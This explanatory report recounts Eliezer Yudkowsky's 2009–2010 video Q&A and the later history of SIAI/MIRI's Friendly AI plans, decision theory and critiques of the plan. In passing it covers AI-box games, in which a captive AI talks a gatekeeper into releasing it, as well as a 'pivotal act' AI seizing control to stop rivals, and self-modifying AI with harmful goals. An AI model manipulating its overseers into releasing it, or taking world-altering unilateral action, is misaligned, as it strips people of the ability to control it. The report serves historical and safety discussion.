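# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2010 LessWrong video Q&A on the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

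## What was the Q&A, and which mistakes had Yudkowsky already admitted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught AI researcher. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In January 2010, a member of LessWrong, the online rationality forum Yudkowsky had started the year before, posted thirty videos of him answering readers' questions. Some questions were about his reading, his family and his taste for anime. Others were about his work, including how SIAI meant to build an AI that would be safe for humanity, how much progress it had made, who might build a dangerous one first, and whether saving the world would justify deceiving people. In several answers, he described mistakes he had made when he was younger.

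The organiser had proposed the Q&A on 29 October 2009 and opened a thread for questions on 11 November. *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) allowed only one question per comment, so that votes would rank each question separately, and Yudkowsky could ignore any question regardless of its votes. The thread drew over 650 comments. Yudkowsky filmed his replies on 11 December, working from the top questions and skipping some, and sent the files eleven days later. The views that people date to 2010 are therefore from December 2009.

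Yudkowsky answered one prominent question in the thread rather than on video, and it bears directly on how much weight his opinions deserved. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the future of AI with him the year before, asked why most academic experts in neighbouring fields who had considered his main arguments did not accept his main claims. Yudkowsky replied that the only academics he knew of who had tried to consider the arguments were Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues, and that Bostrom did not particularly disagree. Hanson pointed to a panel of AI scientists that had recently discussed the long-term future of the field. Yudkowsky answered that he had no evidence they had made more than snap judgments.

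In November 2011 a volunteer transcribed all thirty answers, about 16,000 words, leaving out the hesitations and false starts. The transcript numbers them 1 to 30, so this report calls them Q1 to Q30. The answers were unscripted, and Yudkowsky remarked in Q2 that he would have done better to answer that question in writing. His dates in particular need checking against what he wrote elsewhere.

### The institute and its aims

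SIAI studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Ordinary AI programs of the time each handled one kind of task. SIAI's founders expected an AGI to surpass human ability through recursive self-improvement, in which a program redesigns itself, the new version is better at design and finds further improvements, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky called a program that could start this process a "seed AI" and used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence.

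"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it changes itself. A self-improving system with the wrong goals would get steadily better at achieving them, and by then people might be unable to correct it. SIAI described Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence" in a 2001 Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

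Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the first money. The timeline also quotes the purpose SIAI stated on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yet MIRI (2024), in a retrospective on its strategy, describes the original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Altruist Support* quoted a similar line from SIAI's old website, which said the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity".

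These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. SIAI would have filed its 2000 return during 2001, and by April 2001 Yudkowsky had released a draft of a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*. The institute used the word "Friendly" in its papers well before it changed its plans accordingly, and that delay is the main mistake he admitted in the videos.

By 2009 SIAI had new management and a wider range of activities. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left early in the year, and Michael Vassar announced himself as president in February. In April Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, the long series of essays on rationality that had taken up his time. SIAI held its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in New York in October, and it recruited through LessWrong for a new programme of visiting fellows. Its stated purpose was now to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and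 to foster a research community around it. Work on Friendly AI itself was largely done in sessions between Yudkowsky and one younger colleague, Marcello Herreshoff (Q3, Q11). In November, the month of the question thread, an intern uncovered an embezzlement. Timelines puts the thefts that SIAI reported for the year at $118,803. Yudkowsky did not mention the embezzlement on camera. In Q5 he told viewers that with Vassar in charge the institute could do interesting things with more money.

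### A small doubt and a plan that did not change

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity at about fifteen or sixteen (Q8). He first thought engineering the human brain was the way to get there, read some neuroscience, and then settled on AI. He meant to pay for the AI with a start-up, so he taught himself programming and a little business. He was very glad to have dropped the start-up.

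Yudkowsky made a fuller confession in Q23, in reply to a question about ethics. He had run several "AI-box" experiments, role-playing games in which he played a captive AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. In a discussion of these games, he had said he would refuse to use an irresistible argument, a "mind hack", to win support for SIAI. A reader asked why, if the fate of the world was at stake. Yudkowsky answered that at first he had not seen that Friendly AI would be a problem at all, and had wanted to go all-out on any sort of AI as fast as possible. Even after he saw the problem, he kept urging people to "rush ahead and write code", because he expected others to sneer at him as a luddite who wrote no code and he preferred avoiding that to replanning from scratch. He said he had first taken the problem seriously more because he owed it to the people funding the project,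 especially Brian Atkins, than because he wanted to.

He had told the same story at greater length in a series of autobiographical posts in autumn 2008, which can be used to check his account. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, now on Read the Sequences, describes his 1997 belief that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. He thought he could set aside the possibility that life was meaningless, because then nothing would be right or wrong. In 2000 he realized that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life was meaningless. On his own premises, he could reply that nobody in a meaningless world had a duty to respect that preference. But people who held it would already have a reason to oppose his project and back one that protected them, and his argument was supposed to have ruled out such conflicts.

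So he tried to patch the hole by asking how to write a fallback morality into a machine, in terms a programmer could use, which forced him to think about the details for the first time. Atkins appears in this version too, as a funder who would presumably rather not die and whose generosity Yudkowsky did not want to abuse. The two accounts agree on the facts but draw different morals from them. In 2008 Yudkowsky put his own perfectionism first and used his duty to Atkins to justify spending time on the patch. He added that his reasons did not matter in the end, only that he had looked into the question. By Q23 he was presenting the sense of duty as the cause, which suited an answer in defence of ethics.

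Yudkowsky's earlier account of the sneers, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), is also more complicated. He wrote, "Say, 'I'm not ready to write code,' and your status drops," but added that fear of other people's reactions was only part of it, since he had absorbed the same attitude himself. Above all, he had never felt in his gut that the project could fail and kill everyone. As a teenager he had accepted that he could die, and he always wore his seat belt, but he had thought of the future as indestructible.

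SIAI's activities in those years were consistent with a rush to build AI. In July 2001 it started developing Flare, a new programming language meant to help build the AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), published some months before SIAI existed, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable. He described the target as a deadline, not the most likely date. He argued that the AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, gave someone the means to destroy humanity. After SIAI was founded, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, because better design ideas might let a private team build the AI with fewer resources than he had thought.

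The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), quotes a 2001 forecast that SIAI's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a January 2002 mailing-list reply, *Re: When Singularity?*, which he signed as an SIAI research fellow, Yudkowsky kept the same outer limits for the Singularity and gave 2008 to 2015 as the likelier range.

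### The reversal

A new idea of what intelligence is ended the rush. Yudkowsky described the change in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 posts on Read the Sequences. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate designs, but without foresight. For a science fiction story, he then invented a third case, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind behind it. He looked for what the three had in common and arrived at the "optimization process", anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

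The change of vocabulary mattered because "goal" had always made Yudkowsky think of someone who wants something and might reconsider and want something better. An optimization process has a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that scores the outcomes. With a different scoring function, the same process would steer the world toward a different outcome, and nothing in the process would make that outcome good. Yudkowsky later concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species for no purpose. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He wrote that he had missed this for "six damned years".

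In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he gave the date as late 2002 and said he concluded that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to do this. MIRI says that "around 2003" the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* describes a process that began in 2000 and ended in 2003. The exact year is uncertain, since Yudkowsky warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were present had already corrected him once. But SIAI cancelled Flare in 2003, and in April of that year he told a mailing list that he hoped a book on rationality would attract exceptionally bright programmers, so the organisation seems to have stopped rushing by then.

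Yudkowsky gave a later date for a related change in Q18, when a reader asked what progress he had made in five years. He replied that the end of 2004 was fairly close to the beginning of his "Bayesian enlightenment", meaning his adoption of probability theory as the standard for all reasoning. Bayes's theorem is the rule for how far evidence should move a belief, and he came to treat it as the key to how any mind, human or artificial, should work. He seems to have dated the change slightly too late, since he had published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* in 2003. The enlightenment had therefore begun at least a year before the five-year period, and some of what he counted as progress within that period may be older.

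His second early mistake concerned mathematics. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he used to refuse to define intelligence and did not believe any mathematics of it could exist. He was overreacting to AI researchers who picked a poor definition, built a program to match it and announced success. He had also written off academic AI as "a sick, dead field" after reading too few books about it, mostly popular ones. He called his disbelief in a mathematics of intelligence both one of his best mistakes and one of his worst, because a person who expects no simple answer keeps studying. He had read widely in brain science and evolutionary biology when he might otherwise have been implementing his first bright idea. In the comments, he added that his younger self would have dismissed extreme specialisation as a product of bad incentives in universities. He dated his change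 of mind on that point to his Bayesian enlightenment and credited it mostly to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose writing he found more precise. By the time of the videos he also thought better of academic AI. In Q2 he praised the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for showing him that AI had made far more progress than people gave it credit for. In Q8 he said that he still did not know enough to get the job done and would have to take time off to study more mathematics.

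Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explains why he took so long to worry about AI, but leaves out his failed forecasts and his inflated opinion of his own technical insights. Garfinkel concedes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the oldest of these predictions, and that Garfinkel chose the examples because they were bad. The videos support Garfinkel's point about the forecasts, since Yudkowsky doesn't mention the old target dates in any of the thirty answers, although 2005 had passed and 2010 was three weeks away. The charge about technical insight is less fair, because Yudkowsky has written that he was wrong to think intelligence had no mathematics, which admits more than neglecting safety.

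### Why a sincere error is easier to take back

Yudkowsky used this history in Q23 to explain why he would not deceive people even for the largest stakes. If he had lied in the early years to get others to rush ahead with AI, he would have had to undo the lie as well as the plan when he discovered that the plan was dangerous. Because he had been sincere, he could say what he had believed, what new information had changed his mind and what the strategy should be now. He contrasted this with a story he used to hear from people on other AI projects, that AI would be harmless and would inevitably cure cancer without taking over the world. A leader who recruits programmers with that story will struggle to explain later why they must stop coding and do mathematics for the sake of safety.

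This argument is better than the one he relied on in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled telling himself then that people are poor liars, that others would probably find him out, and that someone might invent a real lie detector within thirty years. A sufficiently good liar could dismiss all of those reasons. The argument in Q23 applies even to a liar nobody catches, because his followers keep acting on the false belief after he needs them to stop. It is strongest for someone who has reason to expect that he is wrong about something important, as Yudkowsky did by then.

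Sincerity made the retraction easy once Yudkowsky was ready to make it, but about two years passed between his doubt in 2000 and his decision to stop. He says the main reason for the delay was that failure did not feel real to him, and being honest with his funders could not do much to change that.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evidence was thin. He said he had not tried it both ways and did not know what an expert liar could accomplish. He guessed that worlds whose programmers start out trying to behave ethically come safely through the Singularity more often than worlds whose programmers start out by throwing their ethics away. As a counterexample, he cited Knut Haukelid, the Norwegian saboteur who sank a civilian ferry with people aboard to keep heavy water from the Nazi nuclear programme. This was the best example he could think of where a ruthless altruist had done good, but he was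 not sure that one example was enough to persuade him.

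## How did SIAI mean to build a Friendly AI, and what became of the plan?

Yudkowsky stopped rushing to build an AI around 2003, but he still meant SIAI to build one eventually. In Q9 a reader asked whether he wanted a theory that might guide other people's designs or a design that someone could build. He answered, "Definitely actual blueprint," and added, "It is the goal of the Singularity Institute to build a Friendly AI." He thought that someone had to do it and that this was how the world would be saved.

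### Nine people in a basement

Yudkowsky's argument for a small group started from computing power. He thought that builders who understood the problem well enough could make such an AI with modest resources. Many people assumed it would take a country's worth of computers, or a research effort like the Manhattan Project, which he put down to their not understanding the problem. But careless builders could also manage with modest resources. He argued that an AI that destroys the world is simpler to make than one that protects it, so if many people knew how to build a mind, one of them would soon build the simpler kind. He concluded that the knowledge had to stay in a group "small enough that there is not one defector in the group", and that this group then had to build the AI.

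This argument depends on the claim about computing power. If a powerful AI takes enormous resources, a lone defector is much less of a threat, but a small group also has little chance of building one first.

In Q7, Yudkowsky said that saving the human species came down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", and that everything else fed into that. He said readers who could invent new mathematics for AI should come and work at SIAI. Those who could write papers at a reasonable pace for a modest salary might join Vassar and his colleague Anna Salamon in a push to publish in academia. SIAI gave interns room and board for about a month while it found out whether they were good at the work. Yudkowsky wanted the papers to attract funding and to get a few of the very brightest people thinking about AI instead of string theory. He also meant his rationality writing to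 bring in recruits.

However, a published paper that attracts a gifted mathematician may also help a careless AI builder, and neither answer explains how SIAI would decide what to withhold. MIRI did not announce a general rule until 2018.

Most readers could not do the mathematics, so Yudkowsky advised them to do whatever they were best at and donate the money. In Q5, a reader asked whether he really believed an intelligent person had only two legitimate occupations: working on the Singularity, or getting rich on Wall Street and giving away all but minimal living expenses. He said yes, with some adjustments. Someone who earned $500,000 a year should probably keep $100,000 rather than $50,000, because more people would be willing to follow that example. He acknowledged that no donor on Wall Street gave anything close to that share.

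"This is crunch time for the entire human species," Yudkowsky said. He argued that an intergalactic civilisation depended on the outcome, and that this outweighed any art or science people might enjoy now. He imagined a teenager, some years after a successful Singularity, asking an adult what he was doing at the decisive moment. The adult says he was making art to inspire people to fight global warming, and the teenager asks what global warming was. Yudkowsky admitted that very few people could live by this reasoning and that he was not one of them. He held doors open for old ladies because he stopped working properly if he was an altruist only in theory.

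The advice assumed that SIAI, under Vassar, could use extra money to do more work. In February 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell asked SIAI whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more activity. According to GiveWell's notes of the interview (2011), SIAI had no "immediate plans for more funding", although one of Vassar's projects, the Persistent Problems Group, did need some. Even donors who accepted Yudkowsky's account of the stakes therefore had reason to ask what SIAI would do with another donation.

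### The search for a successor

In Q11, a reader asked what would happen to Friendly AI research if a meteorite killed Yudkowsky. He answered that Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and Herreshoff would be tasked with recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one appeared. He thought Herreshoff, who was young, might grow into the role himself, but would not rely on it. He knew of nobody else who could take over, and said that if he had, he would already have been working with them.

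Neither Vassar nor Herreshoff got the job. Vassar was still president in August 2011, but the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) calls him a past president, then at a company named Panacea Research. Herreshoff wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013 but never led the research. Luke Muehlhauser, who had come to SIAI through LessWrong, became executive director in late 2011, and Nate Soares followed him in 2015. Soares came closest to the successor Yudkowsky had described, since he and Yudkowsky later judged MIRI's research and wrote a book together.

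Yudkowsky did not think he had been replaced. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that a powerful AI would kill everyone, he complained that after twenty-one years he was still the person writing such a list. He took this as evidence that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that", and said he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse. His test was narrow, because a replacement had to write the list unprompted, and reading it and agreeing did not count. Hundreds of people worked on AI safety by 2022, but many disagreed with parts of the list, and those who rejected much of it had little reason to write it.

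### From building an AI to trying to stop one

Within two years, SIAI's official language had moved away from Q9. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". Its strategies were to solve research problems in Friendly AI theory, gather people and money, and run the organisation better. It did not mention SIAI building anything. SIAI would look for researchers at mathematics olympiads and programming contests, and would hire two more full-time if its fundraising grew by $500,000. Yudkowsky was to "return to Friendly AI research" after finishing his books on rationality, so the plan's central work was largely on hold until then.

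SIAI's push for academic papers started slowly. In November 2011 a LessWrong reader publicly asked Muehlhauser what he would do about SIAI's reputation for lacking rigour, since hardly any academics thought its research was good. But according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although publishers had delayed some of them into 2013.

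In 2013 the newly renamed MIRI narrowed its work to "one thing: research" (MIRI 2013). A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over the rationality training, and Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit. MIRI decided to put less effort into outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI.

It also rewrote its bylaws that year. Under the new text, MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that the wording was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky usually talked as though MIRI, or a group much like it, would create Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit was likely to build the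 first AI.

Yudkowsky's own position had softened only a little. At a meeting in October 2013, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He said the AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project far more worried about safety than any that then existed. He had never had much hope of handing results to some random AI project that was about to destroy the world. But his next task was to describe the open problems of Friendly AI in public as fast as he could, perhaps on Facebook, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the understanding inside a group of nine.

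MIRI also began to aim for a more modest AI. The original Friendly AI would have acted on humanity's behalf in general, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Between about 2015 and 2017, MIRI turned to Task AI, a limited system that would carry out one large task, called a "pivotal act", to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. People could then take their time over the harder problem. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI in those years, recalled discussions of melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI programs. She had suggested using an AI to earn billions of dollars, but her colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger.

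MIRI (2017) announced that its view of the strategic landscape had changed and that it was starting new lines of research, which involved much more software engineering than its earlier mathematical work. In November 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. This was the closest MIRI came in practice to the closed group of Q9, and it did not last long. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI continued to support some of its older mathematical work on a smaller scale.

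After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI turned to policy and communications in 2023, aiming to get governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote, where she said she thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. The new plan could succeed only if the wider world understood the danger and acted on it, whereas in the plan Yudkowsky had set out on video, the wider world was mainly a source of money, recruits and possible defectors.

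Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. It argues that any superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that journalists' reactions were often polarised. The institute expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. It had a communications team of about seven and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race. In-house alignment research had shrunk to a small part of its work.

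MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, fell short of its $6 million goal. MIRI later reported that it had raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. That was far more than SIAI had asked for in its winter drive of 2012, when donors offered to match up to $115,000 in gifts. By November 2026 MIRI was running a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and had published a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in China who favoured international cooperation on AI. It also cited calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees as a sign that the public conversation had begun.

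### Was it a bad plan from the start?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of SIAI on LessWrong in May 2012. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument from SIAI that its AI was safe, he put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent. He thought a theory nobody had tested on anything comparable would probably contain a mistake. He suggested building "tool" AI instead. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He also thought SIAI had accomplished too little to justify confidence in its abilities, and he did not recommend it to donors.

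Yudkowsky replied in June that a large-scale planning tool would still need some standard for what made a plan good, and that people could not reliably check a plan made by something much cleverer than themselves. Drivers can trust Google Maps because they know what a good route is. Muehlhauser's reply in July conceded much of the criticism of SIAI as an organisation and listed improvements. The two men gave good reasons to doubt that a tool would be safe by default, but they did less to answer the worry that even a carefully checked argument might be wrong.

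At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI or on research that anyone could use. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that builders had to design safety in from the beginning. He thought the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. If he was right, MIRI could publish its results and persuade other projects to use them, and would not need to build an AI before they did. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that a safe design could include many ordinary components, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a finished AI.

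Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, had objected to the plan since 2004, when he suggested that SIAI might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and studying ways to increase human intelligence. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he considered how often people had solved philosophical problems and concluded that a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all those it would face.

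He returned to the subject in late 2025. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) gives five reasons why the plan was bad even on what people knew at the time, and even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy:

- MIRI would have relied on its own new and controversial theory of what morality is.
- A small team could not be sure it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was cautious it would never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and if it did switch it on it was being reckless.
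- Success would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most of the world would not have trusted them with that power if it had known, so they would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
- The plan predictably encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made calls for a pause harder to hear.

The comments soon turned to whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. Dai first wrote that MIRI meant its AI to "take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. Habryka had talked with MIRI researchers for hours a week over roughly a decade, and he understood their strategy as making technical progress, building up a research field and improving the judgment of key decision-makers. Taylor supported Dai by citing Muehlhauser's 2013 remark that Yudkowsky usually spoke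 of MIRI creating Friendly AI. Q9 is stronger evidence, because Yudkowsky explicitly says there that SIAI's goal is to build one. He says nothing about ruling the world, though any AI able to stop every other AI would have had enormous power over it. Habryka's experience seems to begin after the 2013 changes, so he and Dai may both be accurately describing what they saw.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that Dai's first four reasons apply to anyone who builds a superintelligence. A large international project, run like the physics laboratory CERN, would also rely on unproven philosophy and miss hidden problems, and it would bring some of its staff close to enormous power. He expected it to do no better than MIRI, and probably much worse. Byrnes said Dai had to show that some alternative was better, since Yudkowsky had always argued that the plan was bad and the alternatives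 were worse. On the fifth reason, he distinguished building a Friendly AI from talking loudly about the danger of AI. The talking may well have sped up the race, but Dai himself had recommended it in 2004.

Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use the time to raise a generation of far more intelligent researchers, for instance by embryo selection. Byrnes doubted this would help. He argued that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them might speed up both. Yudkowsky and Soares have since adopted a view close to Dai's. MIRI wrote in 2024 that both thought people should stop attempting alignment at their current level of ability and enhance human intelligence first.

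Another commenter pointed out that a group can try to solve the problem and decline to build anything if it fails. He would have wanted MIRI to go ahead if it had a real solution, checked many times, and a fair process for deciding how to use it. Dai answered with an example from cryptography. Researchers had published proofs that certain widely used systems were secure, and experts with every incentive to find flaws had examined them. Years later, some of the systems turned out to be insecure because the proofs rested on a false assumption. A small team working fast and in secret on a harder problem would have had much less scrutiny. Karnofsky had made the same objection, which Dai's example supported with historical evidence, and nobody in the thread explained how MIRI would have met it.

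Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, has defended the plan on different grounds, arguing in a later exchange with Dai that it "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand how agents reason, and MIRI did not pour money and computing power into systems it did not understand. When that step failed, MIRI had built nothing dangerous and could change course. Dai thinks luck played a larger part. In his view, Yudkowsky's ideas were harmless because they fell so far short, and if they had almost worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world. Ngo is right about how the plan failed, but MIRI never came close enough to a working design to have to decide whether to switch it on.

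## What research progress did he report, and where did it lead?

Yudkowsky had little finished research to show in December 2009. The reader in Q18 asked about his progress on Friendly AI. He named one definite result from the past five years, Timeless Decision Theory (TDT), and said he had also adopted Bayesian reasoning and gained a clearer view of what the problems were. In the past year he had spent a season working with Herreshoff on something he suspected would be a problem. They now had "a nice precise, formal explanation" of what they wanted to do and why the obvious method would not do it. They also had one workaround, which he called a hack because it lacked some properties of a real solution.

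The work was slow. On a typical day the two men worked over a notebook for two or three hours, one proposing ideas and the other finding flaws, and did the same after lunch (Q3). Yudkowsky then took the next day off, because he had found he could not work on the problem two days in a row.

He did not say what the problem was. He said most of the real progress was on "things I'd rather not talk about", with TDT as the main exception. A commenter under the videos could think of two reasons for the secrecy and thought both were weak. The first was that someone might use Yudkowsky's work to finish a Friendly AI before he did, which the commenter said an altruist should welcome. The second was that his work might help someone build a dangerous AI. The commenter argued that it would mostly help people who took the danger seriously and designed systems they could understand, and that it would be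 good to give them a lead over the builders of neural networks. Another commenter replied that a Friendly AI is still an AGI, so most of the work on Friendly AI is also work on AGI. A third wanted SIAI to publish in journals, where other scientists could judge the quality of the research.

### Timeless Decision Theory

Decision theory asks how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT) to answer a group of puzzles, including Newcomb's problem, the best known. In that problem, a predictor has studied you and set out two boxes, and you may take the closed box or both. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the contents are fixed before you choose.

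| Your choice | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take only the closed box average $990,000 (99% of $1,000,000), while people who take both average $11,000 (99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,001,000). Yet causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, recommends taking both because it counts only what an action causes. Your choice now can't change what is in the closed box, and in either column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more.

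A TDT agent considers how the predictor made its forecast. To be right so often, the predictor must have worked through something very like the agent's own way of deciding. Yesterday's forecast and today's choice therefore match without anything travelling back in time, because the same procedure produces both, much as two calculators show the same answer to the same sum. The agent chooses as if it were fixing that procedure's output wherever the procedure runs. If the output is "one box", the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and filled the closed box, so the agent takes one box.

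A rival account, evidential decision theory, also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the money is there. But under this theory, a mere symptom can count as a reason for a choice. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a disease, and the gum is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse the gum because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene. TDT permits chewing, since the decision has no influence on the agent's genes.

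TDT was not a complete account of how an AI should make decisions. In October 2009, two months before filming, Yudkowsky commented that if he had the complete decision process, he would be "coding it up right now", according to a reader who quoted him in the LessWrong thread *John Baez interviews Eliezer*.

### Wei Dai and the later theories

In Q21, a reader asked Yudkowsky about the most interesting person he had met who was trying to solve Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said that most people who start on their own try to solve AI rather than Friendly AI. He named Wei Dai as someone who had made interesting progress without his supervision.

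Dai had posted his updateless decision theory that August, in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on TDT. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain it with a case called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, and TDT in its original form would refuse because it takes the result into account before choosing. An updateless agent would pay, because it follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before the toss, and a policy of paying gains $45 on average.

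In Dai's first version, the agent chose each action separately, which could lead to a worse result. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and must then choose again after being told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. In February 2010 Dai corrected this by having the agent choose a single policy that specifies an action for every situation it might face.

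In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares combined these ideas into functional decision theory in a paper for academic philosophers. Under this theory, an agent chooses the output of its own decision function that would have the best results. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged, the theory still lacks a full account of what it means to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output other than its actual one.

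The main philosophical objection to functional decision theory is that following it can mean doing something you can see will hurt you. The philosopher William MacAskill gave an extreme example in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left one. Defenders reply that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they save $100 in practically every case, and that it is wrong to judge a way of deciding by its one failure in a trillion trillion.

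The reply shows that it is good to be the kind of agent who goes left. A causal theorist can agree and still say that someone looking at the bomb should pay the $100. But Yudkowsky was designing an agent from scratch, so he had reason to care more about which kind of agent it was good to be.

### Why self-modification seemed to need proof

Yudkowsky also wanted a decision theory that an AI would have no reason to replace. If an agent using causal decision theory expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and knows the predictor will examine its program in the morning, it has good reason to rewrite itself tonight so that it takes only one box. An AI that can edit its own code might make such changes, and its designers would then lose any guarantees they had built in.

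Yudkowsky gave an interview to the mathematician John Baez in autumn 2010, judging by Baez's remarks in *John Baez interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. In it he explained the hope that an AI could keep its goals stable. Gandhi, he said, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. An AI with good goals should likewise refuse to change them. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not turn this into a formal argument.

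An AI might also damage its goals by accident. In Q12 he said that an AI would have to meet a very precise standard to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". If each change carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal error, the AI would have about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. For a 99% chance, the risk at each step would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

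Testing could hardly establish a risk that small. In the transcript of the October 2013 meeting, posted on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky said that after a thousand successful draws from a barrel, he would trust a statistical guarantee about the next draw from the same barrel. But he said an AI that became superintelligent would face conditions no earlier test had covered, and each rewrite was "a potentially critical failure".

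Mathematical proof seemed to offer a way to keep risk from building up with each self-modification. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post announcing his paper with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky wrote that proofs are as strong as their axioms, so if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as reliable as the first. He did not expect proof to give absolute safety, but he thought it suited certain changes early in an AI's development, when it was rewriting code on a computer chip, whose behaviour is highly predictable.

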